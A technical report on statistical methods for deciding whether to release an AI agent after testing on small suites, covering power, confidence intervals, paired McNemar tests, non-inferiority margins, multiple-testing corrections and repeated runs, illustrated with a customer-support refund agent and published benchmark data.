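# Deciding whether to release an AI agent when the test suite is small: statistical power, fixed pass rules, minimum counts and staged canary rollouts

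## The release decision and the numbers it rests on

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps, calling software tools and reading what they return before choosing the next step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process insurance claims. They often change these agents by switching to a newer model, rewriting the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) or adding an option to a tool. Many changes also come from outside the team that owns the agent. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) mentions that a provider may retire a model version or a policy owner may revise a rule, and either can alter what an agent does even though its application code stays the same. Each time, the team has to decide whether to release the new version to users.

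The version now in use is the baseline, and the version proposed to replace it is the candidate. A careful team runs both on a suite of test cases, then uses a release rule written before anyone sees the results to decide whether to release the candidate, hold it for more evidence, or block it. The suite often has only a few dozen cases, which makes this decision harder.

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support agent that looks up orders, applies the returns policy and issues refunds in 20,000 live conversations a day. The team ran the baseline and candidate versions once on each of 40 test cases. The baseline solved 32 and the candidate solved 35, a rise from 80% to 87.5%. If live traffic behaved like the test cases, the candidate would solve the problem in 1,500 more conversations a day. It is harder to tell whether a difference of three test cases is enough evidence to expect that improvement.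 This report uses the same example throughout.

### Tasks, runs and graders

A task is one test case with its success criterion. For the refund agent, a task might consist of an invented customer with an order history, an opening message, facts the customer gives only when asked, the company's policy, and the correct final state of the order database. A second language model usually plays the customer. A run is one attempt at a task, and the suite is the collection of tasks. A grader, which can be code, another language model or a person, decides whether a run met the criterion. The success rate is the share of runs that met the criterion.

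Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* in January 2026. It uses nearly the same vocabulary, but calls a run a "trial", and outlines example graders for a refund task. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to 100 or less, processed it, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket, all within ten turns. A language model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly.

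The check on the records matters because failed runs can look successful. For *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks of this kind in retail, travel, insurance and internal support, and graded them mainly by comparing the final database with the expected one. They then analyzed 79,853 failed runs. In 81% of them, the agent had finished cleanly after calling at least one tool that changes records, so a grader that checked only for those two things would have counted most of the failures as successes.

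### Why the same agent passes once and fails the next time

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally draws each from a probability distribution, so two runs from the same starting point can differ. Setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero removes that randomness, but runs can still differ because floating-point rounding and the way servers batch requests vary. Small differences then grow over an agent's run because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next.

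*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which a coding agent at temperature zero had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, the first run went on to "search" for the class and the second to "check" the source code. The first run then looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task. The paper also reports results for twelve agent set-ups, each run ten times on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. Depending on the set-up, the success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the ten runs.

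The fewer tasks a suite has, the more chance affects the score. *AgBench* (2026) reports three passes over a suite of 60 tasks in which the number solved varied by as many as 6, or 10 percentage points. The refund agent's candidate leads by 3 tasks out of 40, or 7.5 points. Scores on a single task can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, although the researchers had reset the software to an identical state. Simulated customers add further variation because their wording changes from run to run, as Li and colleagues point out about theirs.

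Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured how this affects comparisons. They ran six pairings of an agent with a model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. These percentages do not carry over to a pass-or-fail suite because they come from a continuous measure of quality on one task, but a team that bases a choice on two or three runs takes the same kind of risk.

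An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds consistently. To measure consistency, *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service conversations, introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all of k runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If each run independently has a 75% chance of success, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, about 42%.

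Two agents with the same success rate can have different pass^3 figures, because pass^3 is calculated for each task and then averaged. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass^3 of 42%, whereas one that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^3 of 75%. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times and found a similar contrast between two leading models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 65.4%. But Opus 5 solved 241 tasks every time, never solved 106, and was inconsistent on the other 160, while GPT-5.4 was inconsistent on 334. Their pass^20 figures are 47.5% and 30.6%.

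A team that reports pass^k should also say which estimator it used. Given c successes in n runs, the *τ-bench* formula divides the number of ways to choose k runs from the successes by the number of ways to choose k from all the runs. Three successes in four runs give a pass^3 of 25%. Li and colleagues raise the observed success rate to the power k, which gives 42% for the same runs. Their estimate is biased upwards, but the *τ-bench* estimate drops to zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes.

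### Why suites stay small

More tasks would average out much of the noise, but most teams do not have them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) covers 20 teams in depth. Fifteen of them evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, relying on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests (comparisons of two versions on live users). In regulated fields, where public data are lacking, teams spent months collecting and labelling data for a test set. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. In 70.4% of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and 63% had low confidence that a model update improved the product.

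Even one good test task takes work to build. In the retail part of Li and colleagues' benchmark, the agent has 33 tools, a 945-word policy and a database of 22 tables. The researchers ran every task before accepting it and threw out those with broken tools, ambiguous goals or outcomes that no check could verify.

Runs also take time and money. An agent calls the model at least once per step, and a task can take dozens of steps. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and a pass over a related benchmark with longer tasks at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it priced. The 1,920 runs in *AgBench* took about 440 hours of device time, or about 14 minutes each. In Li and colleagues' retail conversations, Opus 5 processed about 25,000 tokens per turn over about 11 turns. At that rate, one pass through the refund agent's 40 tasks uses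 around 11 million tokens. A team can afford one such pass, but the expense becomes significant when it wants ten runs of each task for every edit to the prompt.

Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, rather than waiting for hundreds. It reasons that changes to an agent early in development often have large effects, which a small sample is enough to show. It adds that more mature agents may need larger and harder suites to detect smaller effects.

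That qualification is easy to overlook. A course page from Anthropic recommends the same 20 to 50 tasks as a gate that runs on every change to an agent's configuration, even one as small as a deleted line of instructions. In the page's example, the deleted line had told a coding agent not to log the contents of requests and responses. Without it, the agent writes code that logs a customer's name and phone number, and one task fails. The gate catches this fault because somebody had written a task for it. No single task would reveal a general drop of two points in the success rate.

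### Three questions in one decision

When deciding whether to release an agent, a team needs to ask separately whether the candidate is better than the baseline, whether any drop in performance is small enough to accept, and whether the candidate could do something intolerable.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how teams at the streaming company Spotify use a superiority test to look for evidence of improvement in measures that a change is meant to raise. For measures that the change must not damage, they use a non-inferiority test, in which they set a margin in advance and look for evidence that any loss is smaller than that margin. In the paper's example, a change should increase the minutes of music people play without reducing podcast listening by more than the margin.

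The refund agent's team might also want to switch to a cheaper model and accept a success rate up to two points lower. A test that finds no significant difference does not justify the switch, because with 40 tasks that result is likely whether the true loss is zero or five points.

Average scores are little help in detecting failures that are unacceptable even when rare. Song imagines a release that raises accuracy from 86% to 91% but adds a 4% regression on a compliance boundary, for instance by leaking personal data or making an unauthorised change. A team that watched only a composite score would approve it. A safety event is a defined action that the agent must not take, such as the refund agent giving a refund to somebody who is not entitled to one. If that happened in one conversation out of 5,000, it would happen about four times a day in live use. One pass through 40 tasks would have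 less than a 1% chance of showing it, even if the tasks perfectly resembled live traffic.

### False passes, false blocks and the power of a test

A false pass releases an unacceptable candidate, and a false block stops an acceptable one. Both probabilities depend on the release rule, and a team can calculate them before running any tests.

In a case much smaller than the refund agent's, the baseline succeeds in half of its runs, and the team wants to release a new version only if it is better. The rule is to release after at least 8 successes in 10 runs. A candidate that is only as good as the baseline will reach 8 by luck 5.5% of the time, and releasing it is a false pass. A significance test is a rule of the same type. A result counts as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more often than a set limit, called the significance level, which is usually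 5%. The 8-in-10 rule is slightly too lax by that standard.

Now suppose the candidate truly succeeds in 80% of runs. It then has a 68% chance of reaching 8 out of 10. This is the rule's power, the probability of detecting a real change of a stated size. In the other 32% of cases, the team blocks a much better agent. Raising the bar to 9 out of 10 cuts false passes from 5.5% to 1.1%, but it also lowers power to 38%. Reducing both kinds of error requires more runs. Compared with 8 out of 10, a bar of 15 successes in 20 runs cuts false passes to 2.1% and raises power to 80%.

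The significance level limits false alarms, and what counts as a false alarm depends on what the test looks for. The test in the example looks for improvement, so a false alarm is a false pass. Many release gates look for deterioration and block a candidate only if it is significantly worse. In those gates, a false alarm is a false block, and false passes come from low power. A team that requires only "no significant drop" after a handful of runs will release almost any candidate, and its 5% significance level does not limit how often it releases a worse one.

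A release rule also needs to cover inconclusive results. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) separates measuring a score from deciding between agents, and wants the evaluator to set in advance the smallest improvement that would justify a switch. If that threshold is 5 points, a lead of 4 tasks in 100 is below it, but the uncertainty may be too large to conclude that the candidate's true improvement is below it too. Huang leaves such a comparison unresolved, which means holding the release. The refund agent's 35 against 32 is also unresolved. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) calculates that an exact test on paired results needs at least six disagreements, all in one direction, to show a difference.

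When a significance test cannot determine whether to release the candidate, the team can use three kinds of rule. A fixed pass rule compares a count with a limit, such as no unauthorised refunds in 300 runs. A failure-count minimum sets how many failures the team must see before it blocks a release or rolls one back, so that a single unlucky run does not trigger either. In a staged canary rollout, the candidate handles a small share of live conversations while the baseline handles the rest, and the team increases the candidate's share in steps as long as the results remain acceptable.

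## Calculating the smallest change a suite can detect

### The range around one score

The baseline refund agent solved 32 of its 40 tasks. Another 40 tasks of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different score, so the team needs a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values for the true success rate. If the team repeated the test many times with new tasks, 95% of the intervals from a sound 95% method would contain the true rate. Statisticians call this share the method's coverage.

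The normal approximation, which most people learn first, gives the interval p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate on n tasks. For 32 successes in 40 tasks, the interval is 67.6% to 92.4%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Forty results are few for this purpose, and the approximation is worst when the rate is near 0% or 100%. For 39 successes in 40, the upper limit is 102%. For 40 successes, the interval has zero width, which implies that the agent can never fail.

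It is also unreliable at ordinary scores, because it estimates the spread from the observed rate, which makes the interval narrow after a lucky result. An agent with a true success rate of 80% will solve 36 or more of 40 tasks 7.6% of the time, and each of those scores gives an interval entirely above 80%. Another 1.9% of the time, the score is so low that the interval falls entirely below 80%. The "95%" interval therefore misses the true rate almost one time in ten, usually by overestimating it.

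In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured this kind of failure across many success rates. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test results for each rate at each of four suite sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to their stated coverage at every size, and the paper recommends either.

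The Wilson interval asks which true rates are compatible with the observed score, using the spread that each of those rates would itself produce. For s successes and f failures in n tasks, with z = 1.96, the calculation is:

- centre = (s + z²/2) / (n + z²)
- half-width = z / (n + z²) × √(s × f/n + z²/4)

For 32 of 40, the centre is 33.92/43.84, or 77.4%, and the half-width is 12.1 points, so the interval runs from 65.2% to 89.5%. The centre is below the observed 80% because the formula in effect adds about two successes and two failures to the data. This also keeps the limits between 0 and 100%.

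The Bayesian interval comes from treating every success rate as equally likely at first, then updating on the results. Here it is 65.1% to 89.4%, so the choice between the two hardly matters. A third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider, at 64.4% to 90.9%.

The simulation slightly favours the Bayesian method because it drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing rates from narrower distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide on small suites, which is safer than being too narrow. The Wilson interval's coverage also varies with the true rate, because the number of successes must be a whole number. With 40 tasks and a true rate of 80%, its coverage is 92.8% rather than 95%.

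These simple intervals all assume independent tasks. If the refund team wrote ten customer stories and made four variants of each, an agent that misreads one story may fail all four variants. The usual correction divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of variants per story and r is the correlation between their results. With r = 0.5, the 40 tasks carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached its stated coverage at all sizes.

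### Comparing two versions task by task

The candidate's 35 successes give a Wilson interval of 73.9% to 94.5%, which overlaps heavily with the baseline's. But comparing two separate intervals wastes information, because both versions attempted the same tasks. Tasks that both versions solve or both fail provide no evidence about which is better. The evidence comes from discordant tasks, which one version solves and the other fails.

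Suppose the refund agent's results break down as follows:

| | Candidate solved | Candidate failed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline solved | 30 | 2 |
| Baseline failed | 5 | 3 |

The candidate gained five tasks and lost two. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, excludes the 33 tasks on which the versions agree. If neither version is better, each of the seven discordant tasks is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Seven tosses have 128 possible sequences, of which 29 contain at least five heads and another 29 contain at least five tails. The p-value, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance, is therefore 58/128, or 0.45.

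The evidence from m discordant tasks is strongest when all m favour the same version, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2 × (1/2)^m. This is 0.0625 for five tasks, above the usual 5% limit, and 0.031 for six. A significant result therefore needs at least six discordant tasks, so the smallest observed gap that can reach significance in a suite of n tasks is 6/n. With 40 tasks, that is 15 percentage points.

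Each loss, a task the baseline passed but the candidate fails, increases the number of gains the candidate needs. With one loss it needs eight gains, and with two it needs ten. The refund agent's baseline failed only eight tasks, so ten gains are impossible. To show a significant improvement, the candidate must solve at least six of those eight tasks with no losses, or all eight with one loss.

The smallest observed gap that the team could call significant is 15 points. The smallest detectable change is larger, because it is the true change that the test would detect 80% of the time. At this suite size, it is about 19 points even for a candidate that never breaks a task the baseline solves, so an agent that starts at 80% would have to reach 99%. If the candidate instead gains 10% of tasks and loses 5%, a true improvement of five points, the test has roughly a 5% chance of detecting it.

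A lucky significant result would also overstate the improvement. An observed gap must be at least 15 points to be significant, which is at least three times a true gain of five points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a long technical review of how to test and operate such agents, describes this exaggeration as a second problem with weak experiments, after their failure to detect real effects.

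Bowyer and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods can instead give a direct probability that one model is better than another. Their simpler version, which ignores the pairing, gives a probability of about 80% for 35 against 32 out of 40. A team may find this more useful than "p = 0.45", but there is still about a one-in-five chance that the candidate is worse. The calculation also starts by assuming that all success rates are equally likely for both versions, which is odd when one is a light edit of the other.

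Pairing works only if both versions face the same task. Jarmak describes a planned experiment in which one agent received the original code repository and the other a transformed copy. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the agents were solving different problems, even though the task labels matched. For the refund agent, the order database, the customer's instructions, the time limit and the grader must all match between versions. The team must also keep the result of every task, since the two totals don't show which tasks only one version passed.

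### How many tasks a given change requires

The calculation is most useful before anyone runs the suite. It starts from the smallest change that would alter the decision, which Jarmak distinguishes from the difference a team hopes to report. For the refund agent, a five-point change amounts to 1,000 conversations a day, and the team might reasonably decide that it does not want to miss an improvement or loss of that size.

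Two requirements then determine the number of tasks. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in that difference. For 80% power, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, so that four out of five observed differences exceed it. The true difference must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors.

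If each version runs on its own separate sample of tasks, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. For 80% against 85%, this is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 900 tasks per version.

When both versions run on the same tasks, the share of discordant tasks, d, determines the chance variation. With D for the true difference, the formula becomes

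n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − D²)]² / D²

If 15% of tasks are discordant, detecting a five-point difference takes about 470 tasks. If the two versions' results were unrelated, 29% of tasks would be discordant and the number needed would return to about 900. Pairing reduces the number of tasks needed only to the extent that the versions succeed and fail on the same tasks, which two versions of the same agent usually do.

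The table applies both formulas to an agent that starts at 80%.

| True improvement | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks, 15% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 6,000 | about 2,900 |
| 5 points | about 900 | about 470 |
| 10 points | about 200 | about 115 |
| 15 points | about 70 | about 50 |

The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so halving the change that a team wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of tasks. A team with a fixed suite can instead solve for the smallest change it can detect. At 15% discordance, it can detect a change of about 11 points with 100 paired tasks and about 5 points with 500. The formulas use the normal approximation, so for the smallest suites they slightly underestimate how many tasks the exact test needs.

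The value of d isn't known in advance, so the team has to estimate it from past comparisons between versions or, if there are none, from a pilot run. The estimate is uncertain. The refund agent had 7 discordant tasks in 40, or 17.5%, but the Wilson interval for that share runs from about 9% to 32%. Detecting a change of five points would take about 270 tasks if d is 9% and about 1,000 if it is 32%. Jarmak advises adding a margin to the pilot's result. Some of the discordance arises because the agent is inconsistent between runs, and running each task several times can reduce that part.

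After an inconclusive test, a team can usefully report the smallest change that the suite could have detected, calculated from a threshold it chose beforehand. Jarmak considers it circular to check whether the test had enough power by redoing the calculation with the observed difference in place of the planned one. A small observed difference always gives low power and a large one high power, so the new figure only restates the p-value.

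### What agent leaderboards can resolve

*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, the source of the six-task floor, also tested how much these limits affect published comparisons. Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 task results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results that includes the full record of each run. They kept seven benchmarks with complete enough records and compared every pair of agent runs on each benchmark with the exact McNemar test. This produced 5,371 comparisons, and they also corrected the significance threshold to account for that many tests.

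*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* then considers whether a buyer who pays more gets a more accurate agent. For each benchmark, it keeps only the runs that no cheaper run matched or beat and orders them by cost, so each run costs more and scores higher than the one before. For 27 of the 35 steps from one run to the next, the available tasks could not establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

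| Benchmark | Tasks | Floor (6/n), points | Smallest detectable change, points | Unresolved steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 48 | 12.5 | 20.7 | 3 of 4 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0 of 4 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 2 of 2 |
| CORE-Bench (reproducing research) | 45 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 7 of 8 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 3.6 | 13.3 | 7 of 9 |
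| τ-bench, airline part (customer service) | 50 | 12.0 | 30.2 | 6 of 6 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 2 of 2 |

On the software-repair benchmark, the best run cost $170.78 and a rival cost $34.16. The rival scored 14.6 points lower, or seven tasks out of 48, but the difference was not statistically significant. A buyer who pays five times as much may be getting a considerably better agent or one that is no better, and 48 tasks are too few to tell. On AssistantBench, the smallest gap that could be significant under any pattern of results is 18.2 points. The best and worst runs were only 15.2 points apart, so no two runs could have differed significantly.

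The researchers estimated the smallest detectable change by simulating comparisons with the same pattern of disagreement as the real data. For benchmarks of 45 to 50 tasks, the smallest detectable change in the table is 20 to 30 points, well above the 15-point floor of a 40-task suite. Different agents on a leaderboard probably disagree on more tasks than two versions of one agent do, so a team comparing a small edit with its predecessor can expect to detect somewhat smaller changes, but not changes as small as five points. Of the seven benchmarks, the airline one is closest to the refund agent's work, and it was the worst at detecting small changes.

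### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

A gate that blocks a candidate only after a statistically significant drop is weak, as the refund agent shows. If the candidate is truly five points worse, losing 10% of tasks and gaining 5%, the two-sided test on 40 tasks will miss the drop about 95% of the time. If it is ten points worse, losing 15% and gaining 5%, the test will still miss the drop about 83% of the time. Cutting the suite to 20 tasks would make the gate even easier to pass, which gives teams an incentive to test less.

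A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof, because the data must rule out a loss larger than the margin. In practice, the team computes a one-sided 95% limit for the worst plausible difference and checks that the limit is better than the margin. If the two versions are truly equal, the number of paired tasks needed for an 80% chance of passing is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d / margin²

The figure 1.645 replaces 1.96 because only losses matter. With 15% discordant tasks and a five-point margin, the suite needs about 370 tasks. With the two-point margin the refund team had in mind for its cheaper model, it needs about 2,300. The number also depends heavily on the candidate's true quality. Passing the five-point test takes only about 260 tasks if the candidate is one point better than the baseline, and about 580 if it is one point worse.

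The team also needs to choose the method of calculating the limit in advance, because choosing after seeing the results would let it decide whether the candidate passes. With five tasks gained and two lost, the normal approximation gives the refund candidate a worst plausible loss of 3.2 points, which would pass a five-point margin. A calculation based on the exact test for the seven discordant tasks gives a loss of 5.6 points, which would fail. In paired simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true value too rarely on small samples, so the normal approximation's result deserves less trust.

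In the leaderboard data, most pairs with no detected difference could not be shown to be equivalent either. On the software-repair benchmark, 40.1% of pairs were unresolved, but only 4.8% had a 90% interval for the difference that lay entirely within ten points either way. A gap of more than ten points remained possible for most of the unresolved pairs.

Something similar happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in April 2026. While preparing it for Claude Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to write at length, developers added a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic tested the change internally for several weeks, found no regressions in its evaluations, and shipped it on April 16. After users complained about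 quality, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The original tests may have included no tasks of the kind the instruction harmed, or too few. Anthropic gives neither task counts nor intervals, so its account doesn't establish which. Missing coverage seems more likely, because the drop appeared when the company broadened its set of evaluations, and it appeared with two models. But low power could also explain why the original tests missed it. If the drop was three percentage points and 15% of tasks were discordant, a paired test would need about 1,300 tasks to detect it reliably. A suite of a few hundred tasks would usually have missed the drop even if it contained the right kind of task.

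More runs of the original suite would help with low power but not with missing coverage. Anthropic partly addressed both problems by promising to run a broad suite of evaluations for every change to the prompt and to gradually roll out any change that might trade away intelligence.

For two other faults from the same weeks, it is clearer whether a larger suite would have helped. One came from a change Anthropic shipped on March 26, which was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, automated tests and the company's own daily use of the product all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, so a suite of fresh sessions would have missed it at any size.

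The other concerned the margin. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users waited so long for answers that the program seemed frozen. Its evaluations had detected a slight loss of intelligence on most tasks, and it judged the loss worth the gain in speed. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on April 7. A non-inferiority margin is a judgement about how much loss users will tolerate, so adding tasks to the suite cannot correct a margin that is too generous.

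### When a few dozen tasks are enough

Detecting a large change takes few tasks. If a faulty prompt cut the refund agent's success rate from 80% to 50%, the formula for separate samples gives about 36 tasks per version, and for a fall to 40% it gives only about 20. A small suite can therefore be useful for detecting breakage, such as a tool that no longer responds or a policy document missing from the prompt.

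Suppose the refund agent's baseline skips the identity check in 40% of tasks, while one candidate skips it in 3% and another in 3.2%. A small suite can easily distinguish the baseline from either candidate, but it has almost no chance of distinguishing the two candidates from each other because the gap between them is only 0.2 percentage points.

The formula gives about 16 tasks per version as the number needed to distinguish either candidate from the baseline. That is an underestimate, because the formula is too optimistic at that size, but a few dozen tasks would be enough. To establish that 3% is really lower than 3.2%, the team would need about 120,000 tasks per version. No practical test suite is that large, and for most purposes the team doesn't need to rank the two candidates. It is more useful to decide whether a rate near 3% is acceptable, which requires a limit on the rate itself.

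As an agent matures and its changes get smaller, the test output doesn't show when the suite can no longer detect them. Scores still move up and down by two or three tasks, and a team used to reading such movements as progress may keep doing so.

### Testing several measures at once

Most teams track more than one measure. The refund team might test overall success, correct refund amounts, identity checks, tone, conversation length and cost separately. If nothing has really changed, each test at the 5% level has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm, and ten independent tests have up to a 40% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Measures taken from the same runs tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance, but it remains well above 5%.

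Splitting the results by category has the same effect and also shrinks each sample. If the team divides its 40 tasks into five categories of eight, a change in one category is statistically significant only if at least six of its eight tasks change in the same direction and none change in the other. Trying ten edits to a prompt on the same suite and keeping the one with the best score is also multiple testing.

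The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests and an overall level of 5%, each test uses a level of 0.5%. McNemar's test then needs nine discordant tasks in the same direction instead of six, so the smallest change that can be significant with 40 tasks rises from 15 points to 22.5. The refund agent's baseline failed only eight tasks, so even a candidate that fixed all eight could not show a significant improvement in the success rate. The number of paired tasks needed to detect a change of five points rises from about 470 to about 800.

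The Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* used for its main results, is less severe. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank. It aims to keep false alarms to a small share of the differences it accepts, whereas Bonferroni controls the chance of any false alarm. On the software-repair benchmark, 36.9% of pairs were unresolved without correction, 40.1% with Benjamini-Hochberg and 62.6% with Bonferroni. On the airline benchmark, the figures were 68.1%, 79.8% and 96.4%. A few errors are tolerable in a leaderboard with hundreds of comparisons, but Bonferroni is a better fit for a release gate where a single false alarm blocks the candidate.

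Correcting for several measures reduces a suite's statistical power, but most teams can avoid much of this loss by choosing one main measure before the test and using the others to decide what to investigate. A sudden rise in conversation length is then a reason to read the transcripts, but doesn't block the release by itself.

When a candidate must pass every non-inferiority test, adding measures raises the chance of blocking an acceptable candidate. It does not raise the chance of releasing one that is unacceptable on some measure, because that candidate still has to pass the test it should fail. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, a candidate exactly as good as the baseline on every measure passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires nearly 98% power on each test, which takes about 800 tasks instead of 370 with a five-point margin and 15% discordance.

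## Getting more information from the same tasks

The refund team may not be able to write hundreds of new tasks, but it can run its 40 tasks more than once. Extra runs make the score more precise up to a limit, which depends on what the team wants to conclude from the score.

### Differences between tasks and differences between runs

A suite's score varies for two reasons. Tasks differ in difficulty, so another 40 tasks would give another score. The agent is also inconsistent, so a second pass through the same 40 tasks would give another score too. With n tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the score, which is the square of its standard error, is

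variance = (between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / n

The between-task variance measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from one task to the next. The within-task variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task adds the most to this average when the agent solves it half the time, and nothing when the agent always or never solves it.

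A team that already reports pass^2 can calculate both parts. The within-task variance is the success rate minus pass^2, and the between-task variance is pass^2 minus the square of the success rate. If the refund agent succeeds in 80% of runs and has a pass^2 of 72%, each part equals 0.08. The standard errors for 40 tasks are then:

| Runs per task | Tasks stand for a wider population | Claim covers only these 40 tasks |
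|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 4.9 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 4.7 points | 1.4 points |
| No limit | 4.5 points | 0 |

The release decision requires the wider claim, because the candidate will face 20,000 new conversations a day. The narrower claim is useful for debugging, when a developer wants to know whether an edit changed the agent's behaviour on known tasks. Even the wider standard error assumes that the tasks are a random sample of live traffic. A suite built from past failures isn't a random sample, and running it more times doesn't correct for that.

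For the same number of runs, new tasks give a more precise score than repeats. Running 200 different tasks once each would give a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 4.9 for running 40 tasks five times each. Repeats are worthwhile mainly because writing a new task takes more work than rerunning an old one. A team that treats five runs of 40 tasks as 200 independent results will wrongly calculate a standard error of 2.8 points and trust its score too much.

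Repeats help more when the team compares two versions on the same tasks, because differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The between-task variance is then the variance of the candidate's gain across tasks. Suppose that on a suite of 40 tasks, the candidate's success rate is 50 points higher on one task in ten and unchanged on the rest, for an average gain of five points. If each version has a within-task variance of 0.08, the smallest detectable change falls from about 19 points with one run per task to 10 with five. More repeats can't bring it below 6.6 points, so they can't make this five-point gain reliably detectable.

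In the original test, the refund agent's baseline and candidate disagreed on seven of the 40 tasks. By the same figures, two runs of the unchanged baseline would disagree on about 2 × 0.08, or 16%, of the tasks, which is six or seven. The original result could therefore be due to run-to-run variation alone.

### How many repeats a small change takes

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many repeats a comparison needs. Their 60,000 runs covered 500 tasks and twelve set-ups, which combined three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings. Across repeated passes through the tasks, the score's standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

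Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. In four of the six pairings of model and program, the standard deviation was higher at zero than at the model's usual temperature, and in the other two it was the same. One model, DeepSWE-preview, also solved fewer tasks at zero, 20.4% compared with 31.4% at its usual temperature. Testing at zero can therefore give a misleading pass rate for an agent that will be released at another temperature.

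At the median standard deviation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that each version needs about 9 passes to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. These figures cover only run-to-run noise because they hold the 500 tasks fixed. With 40 tasks, the noise variance is 12.5 times as large, so detecting a two-point difference would take about 110 passes. This extrapolation assumes that the smaller suite's tasks are about as inconsistent as those in this software-repair benchmark. The 110 passes amount to 4,400 runs per version, or about 1.2 billion tokens at the refund agent's estimated 11 million per pass. The result would still apply only to those 40 tasks.

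Repeats also let evaluators calculate pass^k. DeepSWE-preview, in one of the two programs, succeeded in 34.4% of single attempts, but its pass^5 was only 15.5%. For a stronger model, Devstral-2, the figures were 63.5% and 49.1%.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a single task in more depth, in which agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The average scores of the six agent-model pairings spanned 0.0095, which was less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing (0.0107). They estimated that reliably detecting the differences they observed between agents using the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent.

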